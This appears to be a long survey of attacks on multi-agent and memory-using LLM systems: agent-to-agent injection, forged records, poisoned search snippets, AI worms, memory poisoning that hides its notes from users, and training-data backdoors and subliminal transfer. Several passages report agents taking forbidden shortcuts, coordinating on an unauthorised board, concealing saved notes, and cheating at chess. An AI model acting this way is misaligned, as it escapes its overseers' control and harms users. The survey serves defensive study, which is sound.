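An agent that lacks permission for an action can also request it from an agent that has permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this form of the confused deputy problem. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models for this weakness by trying to get each one to install malware through a direct prompt, hidden text in a document, and another agent that had read the document.

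Of the 18 models tested, 17 ran the command when prompted directly, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent requested it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 had resisted the hidden text, and Llama 4 had also resisted the direct prompt, but all three ran the command at another agent's request.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust their peers more than they trust people or documents. Their 100% figure counts a model as vulnerable if at least one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so it doesn't mean that every request worked. The agent receiving the request also had no job except to carry out what it was told, and it received only the command, without the persuasive text that had surrounded it in the document. This last difference may matter most for connected systems, because the first agent had removed the text most likely to arouse suspicion.

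Wang and Mannby isolated the effect of the sender's role by delivering the same false report in two ways. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's work, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Models seem to trust a tool's output more than a peer's message, even when the words and the source are the same. An orchestrator normally receives its sub-agents' work as tool output, the more trusted form.

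### Forged records

Wang and Mannby's forgery tests used 180 fictional facts and several types of forged record. In all but one type, the same two clues could expose the forgery. It was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the accession line, a registration entry that every genuine record had.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol directed GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers also built a small test system where they could control more details. They counted a failure only if the model had answered correctly before it received the forgery.

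The table gives the number of failures out of 180 unless it gives another total. The "amendment" is a notice that someone has corrected the record. The "archivist's note" is a signed comment in which a senior archivist says readers have misread the record. "Repetition" means several later documents contain the same false claim, and "combined" uses all three methods. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

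| System | Forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Amendment | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Amendment without clues | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex | Amendment | 172 | – | 180 | – |
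| Codex | Amendment without clues | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Test system | Combined | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Test system | Repetition | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

The results for equally strong sub-agents (last column) and for folders without forgeries, where delegation did no harm, both suggest that the weaker model is the cause. The one slight exception in the test system was GPT-5.5 with another GPT-5.5 as its sub-agent, which failed 6 times in 180. That is unlikely to be chance, so the handover itself may do a little harm.

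The effect also appeared in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, where the strong model made no errors in 59 trials when reading alone, while the pair made 32 errors in 60 trials. The attack did not work in a code repository.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

The table supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title and main conclusion. The paper reports only two failures in 1,080 trials for strong models reading alone, but those trials come from four of the table's eleven rows. Across all eleven rows, they failed 686 times in 2,340 trials.

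Delegation made no difference in two cases. Without the two clues, the amendment fooled the strong models almost every time, and in Codex, repetition did not fool any model. Wang and Mannby note in their discussion that delegation did most of its damage where a careful model could spot the forgery but the weaker one often couldn't.

Only three rows include results for the weaker model alone, and in all three the pair failed less often than that model. The difference was small for the archivist's note in Claude Code (20 failures against 22) and much larger for the combined forgery. Delegation erased between about 55% and 90% of the strong model's advantage over the weaker one. That is a serious loss, but an operator who assumed the system was as unsafe as its weakest member would have overestimated the failures in all three cases.

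The pair also failed on some facts that the weaker model got right by itself (15 and 18 in the two Claude Code rows, and 24 in Codex). Some of these failures are probably chance, because two measurements of the same fact disagreed 13.0% of the time.

The main limitation is that the orchestrators had to delegate. In Claude Code, the researchers removed the orchestrator's tools for reading files. In Codex, they could only instruct it to delegate and check afterwards that it had. In normal use of either product, the orchestrator could open a suspicious file itself. The question also differed, because a model reading alone had to choose between two names, while an orchestrator that delegated usually asked its sub-agent for a summary. The researchers could use the same wording for both only in their own test system.

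The work appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, where review is usually lighter than at the main conference. Its controls are better than those of most work on the subject, and the researchers released the individual trial records, so others can check the counts.

### What the summary leaves out

Claude Code makes the sub-agent's reports visible, so Wang and Mannby could see what information the orchestrator had. When Opus 5 read the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 trials, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

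The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 21 of 96 trials (22%) when the report mentioned the problem, and in 54 of 84 (64%) when the report left it out. The omission probably caused much of the increase, but the researchers did not control which reports contained the warning, and Haiku may have left it out in cases that were harder for other reasons. The difference was much smaller for the archivist's note, with 4 failures in 55 trials with the warning and 16 in 125 without it, and could easily be chance.

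Even a report that kept the warning was a poor substitute for the document, which fooled Opus 5 only once when the model read it directly. The orchestrator is partly responsible for the failure because it had the relevant fact and gave it too little weight.

Wang and Mannby suggest that delegating makes an agent verify less. With the combined forgery, Opus 5 used its tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it searched for the answer itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Because it searched less when it delegated, it had fewer chances to notice that the dates didn't fit. The attack failed in the code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search, which is consistent with this explanation. But they call it a hypothesis, and their design makes it hard to test because they had removed the orchestrator's file tools, so it could not look at the record. A fairer test would leave delegation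 in place and vary only whether the orchestrator checks the original.

Information is more likely to be lost in a longer chain. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what agents lose when they pass on rules they have worked out. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. The study involved no attacker, but its lesson applies to the invoice assistant. If the mail reader's summaries leave out a sender's address, a monthly digest can include the address only if it draws on the e-mails themselves.

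Keeping provenance is also more demanding than keeping a link. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts provenance as complete only if an agent returns the claim in the right format, with the same source, evidence and support status it received, and a correct list of the stages so far. The measure applies to one stage at a time. If each of four agents meets this standard 90% of the time, independently of the others, the full record survives all four only about 66% of the time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, also recommends recording which agent introduced a claim, which ones verified it and which merely reused it, because three agents repeating a claim otherwise look like three confirmations.

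### Giving the decision-maker the source

In the simulated chain, five models repeated 751 of 757 errors, but this is weak evidence that they were gullible. They had a report and no evidence against it, so a sensible person would have repeated it too. Wang and Mannby found no mistakes in 780 trials when the first model reported honestly. The errors also disappeared when the five models were shown the original source, although the attacker had misled the first model as often as before.

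A separate simulation with 13 models had a similar result. After a model answered correctly, the researchers removed the source, and a supposed expert contradicted the answer and cited false support. Eight models switched to the wrong answer in 45 to 180 of their 180 trials, while the other five did so in four at most. When the models could still see the source, 12 of the 13 never changed their answer, but GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, did so in half the trials.

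In the smaller test on a real coding agent, with 40 trials for each remedy, failures fell from 15 to 3 when a verifier required a quotation from the original record, and to 1 when it was only told that the documents might be unreliable. There were no failures when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself.

These results are encouraging for a measure that takes little effort, but there were only 40 trials, and a suspicious reader could detect the forgeries. A general warning doesn't help the reader detect a forgery that has no visible flaw. In Claude Code, the amendment without clues fooled Opus 5 in 175 of 180 trials while the model was looking directly at the files.

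### When an outsider wrote the source

Going back to the original document does not help if the attacker has changed it. Deep-research agents, which run many web searches and turn the results into a long report with citations, often depend on pages that anyone can edit or comment on. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and the same pages often came up for differently worded questions.

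The researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to one page's snippet, promoting a product or business that did not exist. They posted nothing on the live web. The page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. When it did, the final report named the fake product or business 38% to 51% of the time. Across all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%.

In one example, Co-STORM recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin and cited a Reddit discussion as its source. Without the attack, its report had cited the same discussion in support of a real restaurant. The citation was correct, since the recommendation did appear on the Reddit page in the simulated search result. But a page's address doesn't show whether one anonymous person added the sentence yesterday, and a reader who sees a numbered reference has little reason to check.

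The false text gained trust as it passed from the search results to the report. Co-STORM added the poisoned snippet to its shared knowledge base every time the search returned it, and the model that wrote the report drew on that knowledge base. OmniThink selected passages by their similarity to the topic and was harder to fool. When the researchers instead added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, the false text made up at most 3.9% of what the systems retrieved, but the reports still named the fabricated item in 30% to 53% of the runs where a poisoned page was retrieved.

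Plausibility seems to matter as well. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the exposed reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest models less readily accept an unknown currency. In a test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM's reports named a nonexistent compound in 46 cases (10%). The researchers added this test after moderators of supplement forums said people were already trying such manipulation.

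In the simulated attack, the researchers chose which pages to poison by watching the agents' own searches. A real attacker would have to guess the pages from an ordinary search engine. The researchers also assumed that a moderator would not delete the false comment first. They didn't attack commercial products, because that would have meant putting false information on the public web.

The false recommendations were hard to filter out. One common method looks for unusually awkward wording, which is often a sign that a program has optimised the text to fool a model. These recommendations were more fluent than the genuine comments, so the filter would have tended to remove the genuine ones. Comparing a poisoned report with a clean one on the same question didn't help either, because the attack changed only a sentence or two.

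Blocking all user-written sites stopped the attack. In Co-STORM, it lowered the average quality score only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the paper's abstract describes blocking as degrading the reports. The researchers think the score isn't sensitive enough to register the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible for restaurants but less so for medicine. OpenAI's deep-research product cited only three user-written pages across its answers to all 176 questions, compared with 623 for Google's, though systems may read pages they don't cite.

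## When does a compromise spread or persist among components?

A forged account number passes once from the mail reader to the planner to the payment agent, and goes no further. A compromise spreads only if each affected component affects others in turn. The invoice assistant currently can't spread one because it sends no mail. If it answered suppliers' emails, and the suppliers used similar assistants, it could copy hostile text into a reply and pass it to a second company, whose assistant could pass it to a third.

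A compromise needs storage to persist. For example, the mail reader might save a hostile sentence to the document store in January, and the sentence would have no effect until a search retrieved it in March.

### A simple epidemic model

Epidemiologists have a model that fits the first problem well. Let *i* be the share of agents that are affected, meaning that they hold the hostile content and act on it. In each time step, an affected agent sends the content to *c* others on average. An unaffected recipient adopts it with probability *q*. An affected agent recovers with probability *r*, for example because somebody clears its memory, and can later be affected again. If agents meet at random, the share at the next step is

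*i*′ = *i* + *cq* · *i*(1 − *i*) − *r* · *i*

The factor (1 − *i*) accounts for contacts with agents that are already affected, which add no new cases. At the start almost no agents are affected, so this factor is close to 1 and the affected share changes by a factor of about 1 + *cq* − *r* per step. The share grows if *cq* is greater than *r*. This threshold is usually written as R₀ = *cq*/*r* > 1, where R₀ is the average number of agents that one affected agent affects before it recovers, in an otherwise unaffected population.

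In a population of 1,000 agents with one affected, *c* = 2, *q* = 30% and *r* = 20% give an R₀ of 3. The number affected grows by about 40% per step and reaches about 28 after ten steps. Growth stops when recoveries balance new cases, which happens when two-thirds of the population is affected (1 − 1/R₀).

Now suppose better training lowers *q* to 8%. R₀ falls to 0.8 and the content dies out, but only after affecting an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. This can still do serious harm if one of them can make payments.

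These are averages, and small outbreaks depend heavily on chance. In the standard continuous-time version of the model, content with an R₀ of 3 that starts in one agent still dies out a third of the time.

### Three demonstrations from 2024

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. The agents paired off at random in each round. One asked a question about an image from its memory, and the other answered and kept the image. The researchers put an altered image into one agent's memory. It made agents produce harmful output and made them likely to choose it again for their next conversation. The image spread exponentially fast and reached almost the whole population. Since it passed only from the agent that asked to the agent that answered, and each agent asks about half the time, *c*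 is ½. The image therefore spreads only if *q* is more than twice *r*, the condition that Gu and colleagues derive.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes a hostile text prompt with instructions for each agent to copy the prompt into its output, so that the next agent would read it too. The prompt also included a task for the agents, such as collecting private data. It spread even when agents did not share all their messages with one another.

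The third demonstration is closest to the invoice assistant. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, first released in 2024 and published at the security conference CCS in 2025, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built e-mail assistants that drafted replies using a searchable store of old mail. A hostile e-mail entered the store on arrival. When the assistant retrieved it while drafting a reply, the e-mail's text induced the model to copy that text into the reply, together with private data. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply. The first version of the paper tested Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, and the later one measured the worm's performance over successive hops. This worm must both spread and persist, since it sits in storage between hops.

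All three teams worked in environments they had built themselves, with models that are now old. Their experiments establish that self-copying content is possible, but they are a poor guide to *q* for a current model.

### Spread that starts by accident

The content that spreads need not come from an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an epidemic with three processes. In mutation, an agent doing ordinary work finds a forbidden shortcut. In contagion, other agents receive its plan and adopt it. In recovery, an affected agent corrects itself, or someone isolates or resets it.

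As with repeated attacks, a mutation that is very rare in any one session becomes likely across enough sessions. Whether it then spreads depends on R₀, which a lower mutation rate does not reduce.

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested whether agents that rarely start something harmful will continue it. They gave a harmful request to a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with weakened refusals, which inspected the task with two harmless tool calls and then wrote a harmful one. The researchers froze the record after the harmful call was written but before it ran. They then presented the record to a second model as that model's own earlier work and added the word "Continue". They compared the results with those from ordinary tasks and from making the same harmful request directly. A log that the agents could not alter recorded which harmful actions they carried out.

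| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 scenarios, each run once. The increase over the direct request is clear for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, but it could be chance for the other two. The table also can't show that mutation is rare, because a zero in the first column is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, as Wu and colleagues point out.

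The harm seems to depend more on whether the record contains a complete action than on how much of the record the second model receives. When the researchers cut the record short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 22 cases where the part it received ended with a complete tool call, and in none of 38 where it broke off in mid-text. DeepSeek did no harm with any shortened record, which would count as resistance in a test that measured only harm. But it never handled the task safely either, because it timed out or left the matter unresolved every time.

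The experiment covers one handover and counts harmful actions, so these percentages are not direct estimates of *q*. It doesn't measure whether the second agent passes the plan on to a third, and no stage of the study showed an outbreak over several hops. If *q* were 40%, an affected agent would need to reach more than 2.5 others before it recovered. At 95%, it would need to reach just over one.

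### Agents that were clean at the start

If affected agents start spreading the compromise themselves, removing the original attacker may come too late. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents "infected" and defines them as agents that the attacker doesn't control, that answered correctly before the discussion began, and that give the answer the attacker wants after some number of rounds. Earlier defences mostly sorted agents into attackers and everyone else.

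One experiment let attackers take part for one round, then compared three responses: doing nothing, guarding against the attackers alone, and guarding against both the attackers and the agents they had infected. After three rounds, when infected agents remained rather than being covered by the defence, the attack success rate was 11% higher for attacks on memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools.

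Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy in which a second model monitors the messages and estimates whether each agent is an attacker or infected. An agent is unlikely to be infected if none of its neighbours look suspicious, because it must have received the false answer from another agent. The detector therefore uses the map of who talks to whom to correct its estimates. The system then replaces presumed attackers with copies of a clean agent and edits the replies of infected ones.

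With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard lowered the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, and of memory attacks from 38.3% to 6.1%. Across both models and all five test sets, the average reduction is about 33 percentage points compared with no defence, and about 6 points compared with G-Safeguard, an earlier method that looks only for attackers. The comparison with G-Safeguard is a fairer measure of what the extra category contributes. On one of the tool tests, a simpler defence did better, letting through 0.3% of attacks compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

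"Infected" also covers relatively mild cases. In many of the tests, some agents argue for a wrong answer to a quiz question, and an agent counts as infected if another agent persuades it to give up the right answer. Success at this kind of persuasion is weak evidence that an agent would copy a hostile instruction word for word into its next message.

### The shape of the network

The simple model assumes that any agent can interact with any other. In most real systems, an agent has a few fixed contacts, and the arrangement of these contacts can matter more than their number.

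In a line of ten agents, each has at most one successor, so R₀, the average number of agents that one affected agent goes on to affect, can't exceed 1. Suppose instead that the ten agents work under an orchestrator, that an affected sub-agent has a 30% chance of affecting the orchestrator, and that an affected orchestrator has a 50% chance of affecting each sub-agent. One affected sub-agent then leads to an average of 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.5 affected sub-agents, which is above the threshold of 1. If the orchestrator accepts reports only in a narrow format, and this lowers the 30% to 5%, the average falls to 0.25 and all ten sub-agents are better protected without any change to them.

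Wu and colleagues give a general form of R₀ for systems with several types of agent. For every pair of types, they tabulate how many agents of the second type one affected agent of the first type will affect before it recovers. R₀ is the largest eigenvalue of that table and measures growth per generation. It covers cases where most pairings are safe but one vulnerable model in a busy position keeps the content spreading. The threshold at R₀ = 1 applies to large populations, though. A system of eleven agents runs out of new agents to affect after a round or two, so there R₀ mainly helps an engineer compare designs.

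Cutting contacts lowers R₀ as well, at some cost to the cooperation that the contacts were for.

An operator has to know about contacts between components to cut them, and some are accidental. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, in which each agent is supposed to work by itself. In one, mini-SWE-agent, separate containers (isolated environments on one computer) shared a network by default. The researchers started a small service in one container and read its contents from another. A comparable set-up called Harbor created a network for each project, and the same attempt failed. Neither test involved a model, so the first shows that a path existed but not that an agent would find it.

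### Memory poisoning

Many assistants keep notes between conversations. *Memory poisoning* is an attack that plants a false or hostile item in those notes. The study *Hidden in Memory* measures the attack's three stages separately: the assistant writes the item, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it.

OpenClaw, for example, keeps its standing instructions and what it has learned about the user in plain text files, and loads the main ones at the start of each session. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that starts with an e-mail containing text meant for the assistant. While checking the inbox, the assistant uses its own file tools to save the attacker's note, and doesn't mention the note in its visible reply. In one test, the note claimed that the user's daily limit for payments through Zelle had risen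 to $10,000. The assistant then loads this false claim at the start of every later session.

The attackers' program was trained against a copy of such an assistant and rewarded for e-mails that made the assistant save the note without mentioning it in the reply. In 56 new test cases, the whole sequence succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 running in the background, and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. Crude requests to save something without mentioning it mostly failed. Each test began with the e-mail already in the inbox, so the figures don't account for spam filters.

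An attacker may not even need to send a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, covers agents that save past cases and consult them as examples. An ordinary user can attack such an agent by asking ordinary-looking questions, and the saved answers later mislead the agent when someone else asks about a related subject. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, as did more than 70% of the attacks. The article adds that a later paper on agents for health records describes the test conditions as idealised.

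Planting an item in an agent's memory is usually easier than getting it to take effect. *Hidden in Memory* reports that GPT-5.5 saved planted items up to 99.8% of the time. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) found that agents stored 98% of the items on average, but only about 60% took effect later. A planted item works only if it is retrieved at the right moment. For example, a note about travel bookings doesn't help an attacker until the user wants to travel.

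The coding agents Claude Code and Codex are a partial exception. *Bad Memory* (2026) finds that outside content rarely gets them to overwrite their memory files, although items already in the files do influence them. The difference from the MemGhost result may come from the effort put into the e-mails. It may also come from differences between the products, because *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

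Persistence also helps content spread, because components recover more slowly when it stays in memory. In the second worked case above, R₀ was 0.8 and the content died out. If stored notes halve the recovery rate from 20% to 10%, R₀ doubles to 1.6 and the same content spreads, even though it is no more persuasive. Cleanup must also reach every copy, and Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sub-agents made this difficult. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, since repaired, through which one poisoned memory could reach other sessions, users and sub-agents.

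### Why a check of each message can miss it

A filter that checks each message as it arrives may find nothing wrong with "Requests from this supplier have already been approved", since an honest colleague might write the same thing. By the time that sentence causes damage, it is in the assistant's own notes, and the incoming message is a genuine invoice. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* finds that defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. Its six classes of attack include several that contain no overt command, such as a false precedent or an invented fact that agrees with company policy.

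*MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) identifies two kinds of record that pass a check when written but do harm later: those activated by a trigger, and those that are harmful only in combination. As an example of the second kind, one note in the invoice assistant's store might say that a supplier's current bank details are always in its latest letter, and another record might be a letter containing the attacker's account number. A filter could reasonably pass both, but when the planner retrieves them together, they amount to an instruction to pay the attacker.

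The largest set of such attacks is in an IEEE Access study by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks fell into four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift, in which behaviour shifts a little at a time. The Regina researcher writes in The Conversation that backdoor and slow-drift attacks could get past evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some agents also looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

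The researchers recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* notes that they constructed their attacks for the purpose, so the results do not show how common such attacks are in practice. The same report describes a test by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 in which hostile content altered the summary that an Amazon Bedrock agent wrote at the end of a session, and the next session started from that summary.

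Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence so far involves companies promoting themselves. Microsoft (2026) found companies publishing links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt telling it to remember the company as a source to recommend. The results varied by product and over time. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers.

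### Simulated and deployed populations

Simulated populations are in some ways too favourable to the attacker. A million copies of one model share every weakness, whereas an attack that works on one company's assistant may fail on its supplier's, as the uneven results across models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition suggest. Deployed agents also seldom chat with random partners. Many of their sessions end within minutes and their contents are not carried over, which produces a high recovery rate without any deliberate defence. A worm in real e-mail must also get through spam filters and past people who may notice an odd reply.

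In other ways the simulations are too optimistic, because they include only the channels that the researchers put in, while real agents can find others. Wu and colleagues took their question from an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. Those numbers are consistent with spread from agent to agent but don't establish it, because the agents had similar tasks and may have hit on the same idea independently, or found the board through the public web. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need a record of which agent read which message and what it did next. The same record would supply the first values of *c*, *q* and *r* measured outside an experiment.

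## How does manipulation pass from one model to another during training?

Developers rarely train a model from scratch. They may start from someone else's model, train on text that another model wrote, use a model to choose or score their examples, or reuse the records of an earlier version. Each of these practices can pass manipulation from one model to another, though more slowly than in a running system, and the attacker may no longer be active when the effect appears.

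The developer of a model often can't see what it has inherited from another model. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, so 78% is about 14 people.

### A manipulated base model

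A base model is a general-purpose model trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Other developers adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The company with the invoice assistant might download a base model and fine-tune it on old invoices to make its mail reader. If the base model has a backdoor, the mail reader starts out with it too.

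An attacker can plant the backdoor by altering a model's parameters and publishing the result. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this model poisoning and treat it separately from data poisoning. It requires control of the model file, whereas an attacker who plants documents where the base model's makers will collect them only needs to be able to publish text.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an unrealistic amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded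 if the trained model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which may be why the number of poisoned documents required stays about the same.

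Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training set. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's quality filters, and a page of random tokens is the kind of text these filters are meant to catch. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether more complicated ones would need more documents.

It is also uncertain whether the backdoor would survive a second developer's fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test their models against realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings on the subject inconclusive. They did continue training a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German at a trigger, using clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on the way they had mixed the poison into the earlier training.

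Fine-tuning can introduce a backdoor as well as weaken one. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate. Diluting suspect data with clean data therefore looks like a poor defence against backdoors.

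A developer who receives a model has its parameters and can test its behaviour, but usually doesn't have its training data. Ordinary tests reveal little. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly different, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

### A teacher whose outputs train a student

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, filters the answers and trains the student on those that remain. An attacker who has poisoned the teacher normally does not control the questions, which makes it considerably harder to pass the manipulation on to the student.

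Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher model. Some versions made a false claim, such as a wrong value for the mathematical constant e, and others had a backdoor. Most of the backdoors worked well on the teacher, but when the researchers gave it ordinary questions, hardly any of its answers contained the poison. The paper reports a share below 0.1%, though its tables show up to 0.45% for the backdoors and 1.1% in one test of a false claim.

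The poisoning didn't pass from the teacher model to the student because almost none of the training questions concerned the poisoned subject. The researchers examined 4.3 million questions from three common training sets, and at most 0.24% of the questions in any comparison concerned that subject. By this reasoning, poisoning more of the teacher's data wouldn't help the attacker.

Their own attack avoids this problem by hiding the false claim inside answers about other subjects, at points where the text could continue in many different ways. The teacher learns to insert the claim almost anywhere, so it can reach the student even if the student's developer never asks about it. When the researchers poisoned 2% of the teacher's training examples this way, between 14% and 88% of the teacher's answers contained the claim, making it far more common in the student's training data than in the teacher's.

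They also trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Over five generations, ordinary poisoning lost much of its effect after the first model, while the new attack kept about the same strength.

The attack often works less well on the teacher. One backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 56.6%, although poisoning half the examples in the old way and half in the new restored it. The measure of spread can also overstate the attack's success, because it counts any answer that contains the claim. In one published example, the teacher wrote that e is 3.14 and immediately added that this is really the value of pi.

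Training sets are usually too large for a student's developer to read in full, although anyone who did read this text would easily spot an insult to a politician in the middle of a travel itinerary. Liang and colleagues tried an automatic detector that looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is. It caught 87% of the claims inserted at random places, but only 29% when the attacker chose the place and had a model write connecting sentences around the claim. It also wrongly flagged about one clean example in seven. The researchers call it a preliminary defence.

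### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait that nobody can find in the teacher's text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats part of it. The experimenter tells a teacher to love a certain animal, then has it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. A student trained on what remains tends to name that animal as its favourite more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

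In the original study, the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, and found no transfer in either direction. One explanation is that the instruction given to the teacher acts as a constant push on its internal activity, and the student learns a similar push from the numbers. There would be no reason to expect a model with different internals to respond the same way.

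Even when teacher and student share a base model, the effect varies a great deal. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker on Google's Gemma and almost absent on Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. The effect grew stronger with shorter numbers, although the researchers had expected these to carry less of the signal.

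The student's developer could hardly have found the trait in the data. A classifier trained to tell one teacher's numbers from the control numbers did little better than guessing. The change was easier to see in the student's answers, as Qwen's share of proper answers to the animal question fell from about 99% to 50%. The developer might notice that something had gone wrong without knowing what. Testing for the teacher's known faults may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour can strengthen the student's preference for a different colour more than for the same one.

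Training can pass on a hidden backdoor as well as a harmless trait such as a favourite colour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

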